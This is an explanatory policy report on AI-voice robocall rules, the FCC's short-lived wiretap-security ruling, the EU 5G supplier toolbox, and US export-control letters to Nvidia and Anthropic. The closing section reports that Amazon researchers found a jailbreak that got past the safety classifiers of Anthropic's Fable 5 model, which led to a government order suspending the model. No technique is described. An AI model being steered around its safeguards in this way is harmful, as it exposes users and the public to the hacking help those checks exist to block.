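On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's urged Democrats to "save" their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had asked an associate to make the recording with AI and had ordered calls to about 25,000 numbers. The calls displayed the phone number of a former state Democratic leader without permission. Kramer's contractors had placed 9,581 of the calls by 7:12 that evening, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025).

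The FCC voted on its ruling on 2 February, twelve days after the Biden calls, and released it on 8 February. It could move this fast partly because it had already started work. Akin's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the ruling to an inquiry that the FCC opened in November 2023, in which it said that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 law and asked for comments. Twenty-six state attorneys general supported this reading five days before the calls, and no commenter opposed it.

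The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 bans calling homes with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed or an exemption applies. Congress did not define "artificial". In its ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking. It also cited a 2023 federal appeals court decision that described an artificial voice as including a human-like sound produced by AI.

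The law firm alert *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that robocalls with AI voices remain legal, contrary to news reports, but callers must follow the rules for other artificial voices. These include getting consent, saying who is responsible for the call and, for telemarketing, offering a way to opt out.

The ruling matters most for programs that hold a conversation. The FCC rejected in advance the argument that an AI agent is equivalent to a live salesperson because it makes up its sentences as it goes instead of playing a recording. If a roofing company used such an agent to phone 10,000 homeowners who never agreed to be called, each homeowner could sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the law knowingly. The calls could therefore cost the company between $5 million and $15 million.

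### Who paid for the calls

The penalties for the Biden calls did not depend on the AI-voice ruling.

| Case | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | 2009 law against deceptive caller ID | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| FCC against Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls | FCC rule on verifying caller ID | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | State laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all charges, June 2025 |
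| League of Women Voters and three voters against Kramer | Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and state election laws | Default judgment, late 2025 |

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which one commissioner opposed, fined Kramer for displaying a false caller ID number. The case against him would have been the same if he had hired a person to imitate the voice. The FCC had first proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, which had given the calls the highest grade of caller ID verification without checking that the caller had any right to use the number.

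At the criminal trial, the defence argued that the message never named Biden and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary. CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reported that the jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges and 11 lesser ones. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine.

The civil suit did use the TCPA. Kramer never responded to it, so the court treated the allegations as true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge proposed $7,500 for each of the three voters, including $1,500 for the TCPA violation. The judge based the finding of a violation on the statute's text and did not cite the AI-voice ruling at that point. The ruling was not needed because Kramer had played a recording, which is "prerecorded" whether a person or a machine made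 it. The district court then entered judgment against Kramer with damages and an injunction. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the plaintiffs would consider further action if he did not pay.

In September 2024 the FCC also published a proposal for a binding rule, under the same title as the ruling, that would make callers disclose their use of AI both when they ask for consent and at the start of each call. By June 2025 the FCC had not finalised the proposal, and Congress had not amended the TCPA to cover AI voices. That month the Supreme Court made the FCC's ruling easier to contest.

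### McLaughlin v. McKesson

Until then, most federal trial judges had to accept the FCC's reading of the TCPA. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) explains that the Hobbs Act gives the appeals courts exclusive power to determine whether most FCC orders are valid, and that challengers must file within 60 days. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor lists seven appeals courts that had read the Act to require trial judges to follow the FCC's interpretations. In those regions, the roofing company could have contested the AI-voice ruling only until the spring of 2024, perhaps before it had bought its AI agent.

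In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a chiropractic practice brought a class action over unwanted advertising faxes. During the case, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling that the TCPA does not cover faxes received through online services. The lower courts followed the ruling, which undid the class action.

On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three. It held that trial judges in civil enforcement cases must interpret the statute themselves, while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's view, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. *Loper Bright* had already ended deference to agencies on unclear statutes, and *McLaughlin* removed a separate obstacle for people who had missed the 60-day deadline. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that the Hobbs Act was meant to prevent this, as quoted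 in Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts*. In Kagan's view, someone who passes up early review cannot contest the order's validity in a later case.

The roofing company can therefore now ask a trial judge to reject the FCC's reading. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects such challenges, since it is debatable whether a voice generated from a real person's is "artificial". The company could argue that Congress had robotic voices in mind in 1991. No court appears to have applied or rejected the AI-voice ruling since *McLaughlin*, so the best evidence of how a challenge would fare is how judges have treated the FCC's other readings of the TCPA.

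The results are mixed:

- **Text messages as calls.** In January 2026 a federal appeals court on the West Coast held that a text message is a "call", and reached this from the statute's plain language without deferring to the FCC (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026)). It rejected a claim that a video embedded in a text broke the ban on artificial or prerecorded voices.
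- **Texts to people on the do-not-call list.** Trial judges disagree on whether this part of the law covers texts, according to Kennedys' *Post-chevron chaos*. In a case that Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Message Received* (2026) describes, a Pennsylvania court agreed with the FCC and gave its interpretation "considerable weight".
- **Written consent.** The FCC had long required written consent for telemarketing calls that use a prerecorded or artificial voice. The federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states rejected this requirement, because the TCPA asks only for "prior express consent" (Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*). Perkins Coie's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls* notes that a Maryland trial court has since agreed.

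Judges seem most willing to side with the FCC where ordinary English supports its reading, and the written-consent requirement failed because the FCC had added a word to the statute. The core of the AI-voice ruling should therefore survive, since "artificial" naturally describes a computer-generated voice. The consent requirement is less secure. The FCC repeated in the ruling that telemarketers who use AI voices need written consent, but in Texas the roofing company could now rely on consent a homeowner had given over the phone.

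### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap law

In September 2024 the press revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into American telecoms companies. The group entered at least eight, largely through known flaws that the companies had not fixed. The hackers also accessed data from the systems carriers use for lawful wiretaps, according to the privacy group EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025).

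FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel sent the other commissioners a draft ruling in early December 2024, and the commission adopted it on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. Telecompetitor's *FCC Chair Addresses Cybersecurity, Says CALEA Requires Network Vigilance* (2024) quoted her defence of the speed: "We do not have the luxury of waiting". This time the FCC had not first asked the public to comment on its interpretation of the law.

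The ruling interpreted section 105 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), the 1994 law that makes carriers build their networks so that police can carry out authorised wiretaps. Under this section, a carrier must ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises", the places where it routes calls, happens only with legal authority and the involvement of one of its employees.

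The FCC argued that if only authorised interceptions may happen, a carrier must prevent all others, including those by hackers. It also argued that the carrier must protect its whole organisation, because an intruder can get into an office computer and move from there to the switches. The FCC thought carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also proposed binding rules that would require a much wider group, including broadcasters and satellite companies, to write cybersecurity plans.

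Three trade associations for wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to reconsider in February 2025, and EPIC opposed them. On 20 November the FCC, now under chairman Brendan Carr, voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposed rules. The legal case in FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) makes three main points:

- **Power to enforce.** Congress let the FCC make rules under CALEA and enforce those rules, but left enforcement of the statute itself to the courts. The FCC had acted on this understanding in 2006, when it turned another part of CALEA into rules so that it could enforce it.
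- **Place.** The words "within its switching premises" cannot cover a carrier's entire business.
- **Type of intrusion.** Courts generally read "interception" as capturing a communication while it is travelling. Strong passwords also protect stored data, which section 105 does not cover.

If hackers exploited a weak password to copy a year of customers' billing records from a server at a carrier's head office, that password would probably put the carrier in breach of section 105 under the January reading. It would not under the November reading, because the hackers intercepted no live communication and the server was outside the switching premises. A wiretap started by hackers inside a switch would be much closer to what the section describes.

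The new majority also thought the ruling was bad policy. It found the duty too vague for a carrier to know which weaknesses to fix first, and objected that it was the same for every carrier regardless of size or risk. Carr said he had been advised in January that the ruling would discourage companies from cooperating with the government. The carriers had since told the FCC they were patching equipment faster, tightening access and sharing more information about threats.

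Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, calling the reliance on voluntary promises "governing by hope rather than by duty". She argued that section 105 does place a duty on carriers, that nobody could measure whether they had kept their commitments, and that existing requirements had not stopped Salt Typhoon. She had offered to work on a bipartisan rule with public comment, but the majority declined.

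The majority has the better legal argument, mainly because Congress wrote "switching premises" into the statute. In January the commission tried to get around those words by reasoning that an attack can start elsewhere in a network, which is true but doesn't change the wording. Gomez is more persuasive about what should have happened next. The majority criticised the January ruling for its lack of public comment, but then cancelled the proposal that would have invited comment. Its evidence that voluntary measures were working came from the industry that had asked for the withdrawal.

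### Why the first reading lasted

Both rulings went from draft to adoption in only weeks, so speed does not explain why they ended differently. As a commissioner, Carr joined the unanimous vote for the AI-voice ruling and dissented from the network-security ruling under CALEA. As chairman, he does not appear to have withdrawn the AI-voice ruling. USTelecom, the broadband association, asked the FCC to confirm that the TCPA covers AI voices, and a year later was one of three groups that petitioned against the CALEA ruling.

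The first ruling restricted people who make robocalls, while the second would have restricted USTelecom's own members, which probably influenced its position. But the FCC had also prepared the first reading better. It had tested the idea in a public inquiry before the emergency, and the reading relied only on the ordinary meaning of one word. The CALEA reading relied on a chain of reasoning that the FCC had not invited anyone outside the agency to criticise.

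A binding rule would have been harder to undo, because the new majority would normally have had to put a repeal through notice and comment. It could drop the declaratory ruling with a single vote. The outgoing commission did not have time to complete a rule in its last five days in January, but the intrusions had been public since September.

The withdrawal may also have a longer effect than a change of policy would, because the FCC declared the January reading unlawful. Gomez warned that this will hamper the agency in responding to the next attack. A future commission could return to the wider reading, but carriers would cite the 2025 order against it in court, and after *Loper Bright* the judges would not have to defer to either version.

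## The EU toolbox on 5G suppliers, 2020 to 2026

The FCC wanted its short-lived network-security ruling to keep hackers out of phone networks. European governments also worried that the companies building those networks might let a foreign government in. In January 2020 the EU's member states agreed on a non-binding "toolbox" of measures for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. By May 2023 only ten of the 27 had used its central measure, restricting suppliers they considered risky. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making such restrictions compulsory.

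### Why the EU chose a non-binding text

A company that sells mobile network equipment usually also updates the software and helps with repairs, often remotely. If its home government could force it to cooperate, that government might be able to intercept calls or shut down the service. Operators cannot switch suppliers quickly because replacing the equipment takes years. In Europe the concern centred on two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, whose main rivals are the European firms Ericsson and Nokia. Huawei denies that it would spy for Beijing.

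The EU had limited power to act because its founding treaty makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Governments also disagreed about how far to trust Huawei. The European Commission therefore began with a recommendation in March 2019, which asked each state to assess its own risks and then work with the others on a joint assessment and a common set of measures, the toolbox (European Commission 2020). The assessment came out in October 2019 and the toolbox on 29 January 2020.

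The NIS Cooperation Group, in which national authorities meet the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, produced the toolbox. According to EUbusiness (2020), the toolbox respected national powers, and states could go further than it proposed.

### What makes a supplier "high-risk"

The toolbox has eight strategic and eleven technical measures. The technical measures cover areas such as access controls, software updates and the physical protection of sites. The strategic measures deal mainly with regulators' powers and operators' choice of suppliers. Under the most contested measure, states should assess suppliers and restrict those they consider high-risk, excluding them from key parts of the network if necessary.

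The key parts of a 5G network include the core, which directs traffic and manages the network, and the radio access network, the antennas and base stations that connect to people's phones. Operators care a great deal whether a ban covers radio equipment, because they have far more of it than core equipment.

The toolbox names no company or country. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Second report on Member States' Progress in implementing the EU Toolbox* (2023) summarises the criteria it recommends:

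- how likely a non-EU country is to interfere with the supplier, judging by its ties to that country's government and whether the country's laws contain democratic checks
- whether the supplier can be relied on to keep delivering
- the quality of its products and security practices

States can add their own information, such as warnings from their intelligence services. A company's home country therefore counts against it but does not alone decide the outcome.

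### Many laws, few restrictions

The NIS Cooperation Group reported on progress in July 2020 and June 2023. Its figures come from the governments themselves, some of which withheld details because they considered them secret or had not yet made a decision. The table shows how many of the 27 states reported fully implementing each measure.

| Measure | June 2020 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger powers for national authorities | 6 | 23 |
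| Audits of operators | 7 | 18 |
| Limits on outsourcing the running of networks | 5 | 12 |
| More than one supplier for each operator | 2 | 9 |
| A balance of suppliers across the country | 1 | 3 |
| Strict access controls | 7 | 19 |
| Secure software updates | 3 | 19 |

Many more EU states had the power to restrict high-risk suppliers than had used it. In 2020 the European Commission found restrictions in place in only "a few" states. By May 2023, 21 had passed laws that let them restrict suppliers and three more were preparing such laws, but only ten had imposed restrictions. At least six of the ten covered radio equipment, and the other four kept the scope secret. Another three states were working on restrictions, and 14 had none in place or in preparation.

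Member states were quickest to adopt measures that applied to every operator, and slower to adopt those that would require operators to replace equipment or would single out a Chinese company. Several said a balance of suppliers was hard to achieve in a small market.

The report did not name the states in each group, but many of the national decisions are public:

- **Acted early.** Sweden barred Huawei and ZTE from its new 5G networks in October 2020. Estonia's parliament passed its law in December 2021.
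- **Acted late.** Germany waited until July 2024, when it agreed with its operators that they would remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from the core by the end of 2026 and replace critical management systems in the rest of the network by the end of 2029. Ireland was still drafting a law on high-risk vendors in early 2022, according to the 5G Observatory's *5G cybersecurity toolbox implementation*.
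- **Held back.** Hungary had announced in 2019 that Huawei would help build its 5G network, and did not publicly restrict the company in the years that followed. Spain passed a law in 2022 but had not used it to name any high-risk supplier by mid-2025.

In at least eight states, one or more operators switched from Huawei or ZTE to Ericsson or Nokia for 5G radio equipment, in some cases before the government had decided anything. In at least two states, an operator switched from Ericsson or Nokia to Huawei or ZTE. The toolbox may have encouraged operators to leave the Chinese suppliers by signalling that bans were likely, but American sanctions had also raised doubts about whether Huawei could keep supplying them.

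In June 2023 the Commission increased pressure on member states, and Commissioner Thierry Breton called progress "too slow" (Breton (2023), in *Speech by Commissioner Breton on the cybersecurity of 5G networks*). The European Commission's *Implementation of the 5G cybersecurity Toolbox* (2023) stated that Huawei and ZTE posed "materially higher risks" than other suppliers and that national bans on them were justified. The Commission also applied the toolbox's criteria to its own communications and to EU funding programmes, where it could act without the states. The NIS Cooperation Group's report added that the Commission would explore legislation if states failed to act.

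### Challenges in national courts

Soon after the toolbox came out, Jones Day's *Member State Implementation of the EU 5G Toolbox* (2020) warned that states might use it to justify questionable authorisation schemes or to exclude suppliers without good reason. Because the toolbox was not binding, companies challenged national laws and decisions instead.

In Sweden, Huawei sued over the 2020 ban, which the telecoms regulator had made a condition of its 5G frequency auction. A court briefly suspended the condition, which delayed the auction until January 2021. Huawei lost at first instance in June 2021 and on appeal a year later. It also began arbitration against Sweden in 2022 under an investment treaty. In France, the operators SFR and Bouygues Telecom challenged a 2019 law that requires them to get the prime minister's permission for 5G equipment. The Constitutional Council upheld the law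 in February 2021, despite their complaint about the cost of replacing Huawei antennas.

In Denmark, by contrast, a Copenhagen court ordered the state in June 2026 to pay the operator TDC NET about $12 million because the removal of Huawei equipment from its network had gone beyond regulation (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*).

### Elisa Eesti at the Court of Justice

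The case with the widest consequences began in Estonia in 2022, when the operator Elisa applied for permission to use Huawei hardware and software in its 2G to 5G networks. The authorities refused because they considered Huawei a high-risk supplier and its equipment a threat to national security. COBALT's *Considerations for the restriction of technology on national security* records that Elisa challenged the refusal on 1 December 2022. In May 2024 the administrative court in Tallinn referred six questions to the CJEU.

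Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the CJEU, gave an opinion on 19 March 2026. She first considered whether EU law applied, since Estonia had acted for reasons of national security. She concluded that it did, because the EU's telecoms code covers the Estonian permission system. Covington's *CJEU advocate general indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026) explains that requiring permission restricts an operator's freedom to provide a network, so the state has to justify the requirement.

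The rest of the opinion favours governments, with conditions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026) sets out three main points:

- **Grounds.** A state may exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a risk to national security. It may not act on "a general suspicion", and must assess how the operator would use the equipment and what risks would follow.
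- **Evidence.** National authorities may draw on risk assessments by EU institutions. The court's press release cites the Commission's June 2023 communication on the toolbox as an example.
- **Compensation.** A ban limits how an operator uses its property and does not take the property away. The state therefore owes nothing in principle, unless a national court finds the burden disproportionately heavy.

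The second point would give the toolbox some legal weight. A ministry that refused permission could cite the Commission's findings on Huawei to a judge, much as American examiners cite guidance as an example of sound practice. But the ministry would still have to connect those findings to the equipment it had refused. It could more easily defend refusing Huawei software in the network core, with remote access for Huawei's engineers, than refusing an isolated rural antenna.

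The Danish ruling differs from Ćapeta's general position on compensation, though Ćapeta's exception leaves room for such an award. If more courts order payments, governments will have a financial reason to give operators long deadlines.

Denmark had worried that the Estonian case could affect its own telecoms security law, according to MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute*. The opinion does not bind the CJEU, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

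### From toolbox to Cybersecurity Act

The Commission proposed its revised Cybersecurity Act, often called CSA2, on 20 January 2026. The European Parliament's summary describes "mandatory derisking" of mobile networks that would build on the work done under the toolbox. The toolbox's measure on high-risk suppliers, which most states had not put into practice, would become mandatory.

| | Toolbox | Commission's proposal |
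|---|---|---|
| Who decides which suppliers are high-risk | Each state | The EU, partly by designating risky countries |
| Networks covered | 5G and the older mobile networks it builds on | Mobile, fixed and satellite |
| Time to remove equipment | Set by each state, on average two to seven years | 36 months after the EU lists the supplier, for mobile networks |
| Penalty for operators | Whatever national law provides | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover |

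Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports the 7% figure for the most serious breaches. High-risk suppliers would also lose access to EU funding, EU cybersecurity certificates and, unless exempted, public tenders for key equipment (Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package*). DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) lists other proposed measures, including staff vetting and supply diversification, which the toolbox had also recommended.

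An operator with €10 billion in turnover might have Huawei antennas in two countries. One country has ordered their removal within five years, and the other has a law it has never used. Under the toolbox, the operator could keep installing Huawei antennas in the second country while removing them in the first. If the EU listed Huawei under the Commission's proposal, the operator would have to stop installing them in both countries and remove them within three years, or risk a fine of up to €700 million.

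Other parts of the proposal would cover suppliers in 18 critical sectors, including energy and transport. Around the same time, the NIS Cooperation Group's *ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026) gave states new non-binding advice on digital supply chains. It again recommends that they restrict high-risk suppliers at national level, so the EU was still issuing soft law on the subject while trying to replace some of it.

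### Who objects, and what the states have changed

Operators object mainly to the cost. The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that removing equipment could use up money needed for 5G and 6G networks, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The research arm of the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, put the cost at up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's estimate (Huang, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*, 2026).

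Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa* reports a criticism by Iain Morris, an editor at the trade publication Light Reading, that the GSMA is a poor source because it gets much of its money from Huawei. Huawei says it had no part in the report, and Morris accepts that the figure could still be right. Both estimates come from organisations with an interest in the result, so the true cost is uncertain.

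Some governments objected to the transfer of power. In June 2026 the Dutch justice minister, David van Weel, told parliament that the criteria for designating whole countries and suppliers were not clear or detailed enough, and that the economic and geopolitical consequences could be far-reaching (Xinhua, *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros*, 2026). Member states also wanted a more flexible deadline than 36 months, depending on the level of risk and the alternatives available, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

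The member states reportedly dropped the power to designate countries at the end of November 2026. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) attributes this to fear of economic retaliation from Beijing. The EU could still ban or remove equipment from individual companies, and *Cybersecurity Act* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) notes that Huawei remains exposed. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text before the proposal can become law.

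### Agreement on criteria, disagreement on use

The toolbox built some of the agreement the Commission needed. By 2023, 21 member states had or were developing criteria for judging suppliers, and most of these drew on the toolbox. The Commission could therefore propose a law around concepts that national authorities already used, such as high-risk suppliers and key assets. The reviews also gave it a reason to legislate for the single market, because the states had rated the risk of lasting dependence on high-risk suppliers as very high and the risk of problems spreading across borders as moderate to high.

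Despite this agreement, many states did not use the powers. The European Court of Auditors warned in January 2022 that states were diverging and that the toolbox could not guarantee a concerted approach. A year and a half later, more than half still had no restrictions on suppliers. Voluntary measures had worked reasonably well for audits and software updates, but had largely failed to bring about supplier restrictions, the issue that had prompted the toolbox.

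The states' retreat in November 2026 suggests why. They had accepted the toolbox partly because each could decide for itself how to treat Huawei. Without country designation, the proposal is closer to the toolbox again, since a supplier's home country would be one consideration in judging the company. That would also fit better with Ćapeta's insistence on specific assessments, although she was writing about national decisions, not EU legislation.

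The main drawback of the voluntary approach was delay. Operators in states without restrictions could keep buying equipment that they may now have to remove, which makes a binding law more expensive and gives them more reason to oppose it. The EU probably could not have passed such a law in 2020, when governments were more divided over Huawei than they are now. But the Commission knew by mid-2023 that most states were not using their powers, and it took another two and a half years to propose a binding law.

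## US export-control letters, from AI chips to AI models

The US Commerce Department can restrict what a company sells, and to whom, on the day it sends an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one exporter that it now needs a licence. By comparison, the EU took six years to get from its toolbox on 5G suppliers to a proposal for a binding law. Commerce used "is informed" letters in 2022 and 2025 to limit sales to China by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. On 12 June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic, which withdrew two frontier models worldwide within five hours.

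### How the letters work

The US controls exports of civilian items with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter normally works out whether it needs a licence by checking a published list of controlled items, the destination and the customer. BIS can bypass the list and notify one company directly, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence.

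One version of this power concerns foreign military intelligence. If BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or several other listed countries, its regulations allow it to inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence. The company can apply for a licence, but BIS starts from a presumption of refusal. Exporting without one can be a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In 2001, before the 2018 Act, the export regulations already allowed such notices about nuclear activities.

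Commerce does not publish the letters. It has sent them fairly regularly to makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, often before announcing wider restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the agency does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments before sending a letter (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments do review licence applications.

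Congress also kept these decisions largely out of court. The section on *Administrative procedure* in the U.S. Code (2024) exempts export-control functions from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. BIS therefore needs neither public comment nor a finding of good cause, and a company cannot sue on the usual ground that an agency acted arbitrarily. The National Academies described a similar exemption from judicial review in the 1979 export statute. A company can still argue that a letter violates the Constitution or that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but the second claim is hard to win. A bank that receives a temporary cease-and-desist order can challenge it in court more easily.

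### Chips: two letters and two rules

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 chips to China, according to the company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). Officials cited a risk that the chips would go to military users in China or Russia, finanzen.at (2022) reported, although Nvidia sold nothing in Russia. The requirement put about $400 million of Nvidia's expected sales that quarter at risk.

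The letter also threatened Nvidia's development of the H100, some of which took place in China. The government probably did not intend this, because it authorised the work within days. It also let Nvidia keep using its Hong Kong business for logistics until September 2023, according to PC Gamer's *US orders Nvidia to halt sale of $400M worth of GPUs* (2022). A short consultation with the company could have revealed the problem beforehand.

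BIS published an interim final rule on 13 October 2022, seven weeks after the letter. The rule set performance thresholds instead of naming two products, so any company selling chips above them to China needed a licence. BIS also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 with another interim final rule, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply.

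On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20 too, and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later officials added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future", according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, and wrote off $4.5 billion in unwanted stock and purchase commitments. The restrictions also covered AMD's MI308 chip, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

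The restriction was imposed for the indefinite future, but about four months later, in August 2025, President Trump offered to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's finance chief said the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment, and the company warned investors that the arrangement could expose it to lawsuits, Fortune (2025) reported.

The November 2026 interim final rule closed a different gap, which had let Chinese AI developers use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November, the rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten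 Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

The 2022 restrictions have lasted because BIS turned them into an industry-wide rule. That rule is still in force in amended form, and BIS does not appear to have issued a version it calls final. It is only partly entrenched, since the agency has kept changing the limits as chips improved. The H20 requirement came to Nvidia in a letter, and the president could offer, without a rulemaking, to relax it in exchange for money. It is too early to tell how the November rule will fare.

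### The call, the deadline and the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was open to the public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange and block hacking tasks. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

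Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government later approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

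Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, set off the crisis. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and had reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Senior officials then held an emergency meeting, Politico reported in an account relayed by Digital Today. The next day went as follows, in Eastern Time:

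| Time on 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| Early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to the government |
| 1 p.m. | By phone, the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes with the models still online |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |

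The 90 minutes applied to the demand by phone. The licence requirement in the letter took effect at once.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Officials told Politico they had first asked the company to take the models down voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never before indicated that it considered exports of Fable a security threat. Even on the government's account, less than two days passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown. Four members of Congress, two from each party, later asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

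Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said that day that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, although it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

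### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order covered only foreigners, but the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a French engineer in Boston opened Fable, that would have counted as an export to France. Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in real time, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that it had to switch off both models for everyone. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak.

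OpenAI had done something similar when it blocked all of Italy in response to the Garante's 2023 order. In both cases, the regulator restricted something the company could not separate from the rest of its service. Commerce could have given Anthropic a few days to introduce checks, or exempted allied countries and the company's own staff, as it later did for some users.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

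Anthropic did not sue over the letter. It sent technical staff to Washington, and the dispute moved quickly:

- **13–14 June.** David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's AI chief, wrote that the problem should be easy to resolve and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court".
- **15 June.** Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department.
- **16 June.** The talks ended without agreement. Bloomberg published the letter the same day.
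- **18 June.** The four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions about the letter's legal basis, the evidence and the criteria for lifting it.
- **23 June.** Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued the government.
- **26 June.** Lutnick exempted some users of Mythos 5.
- **30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day.

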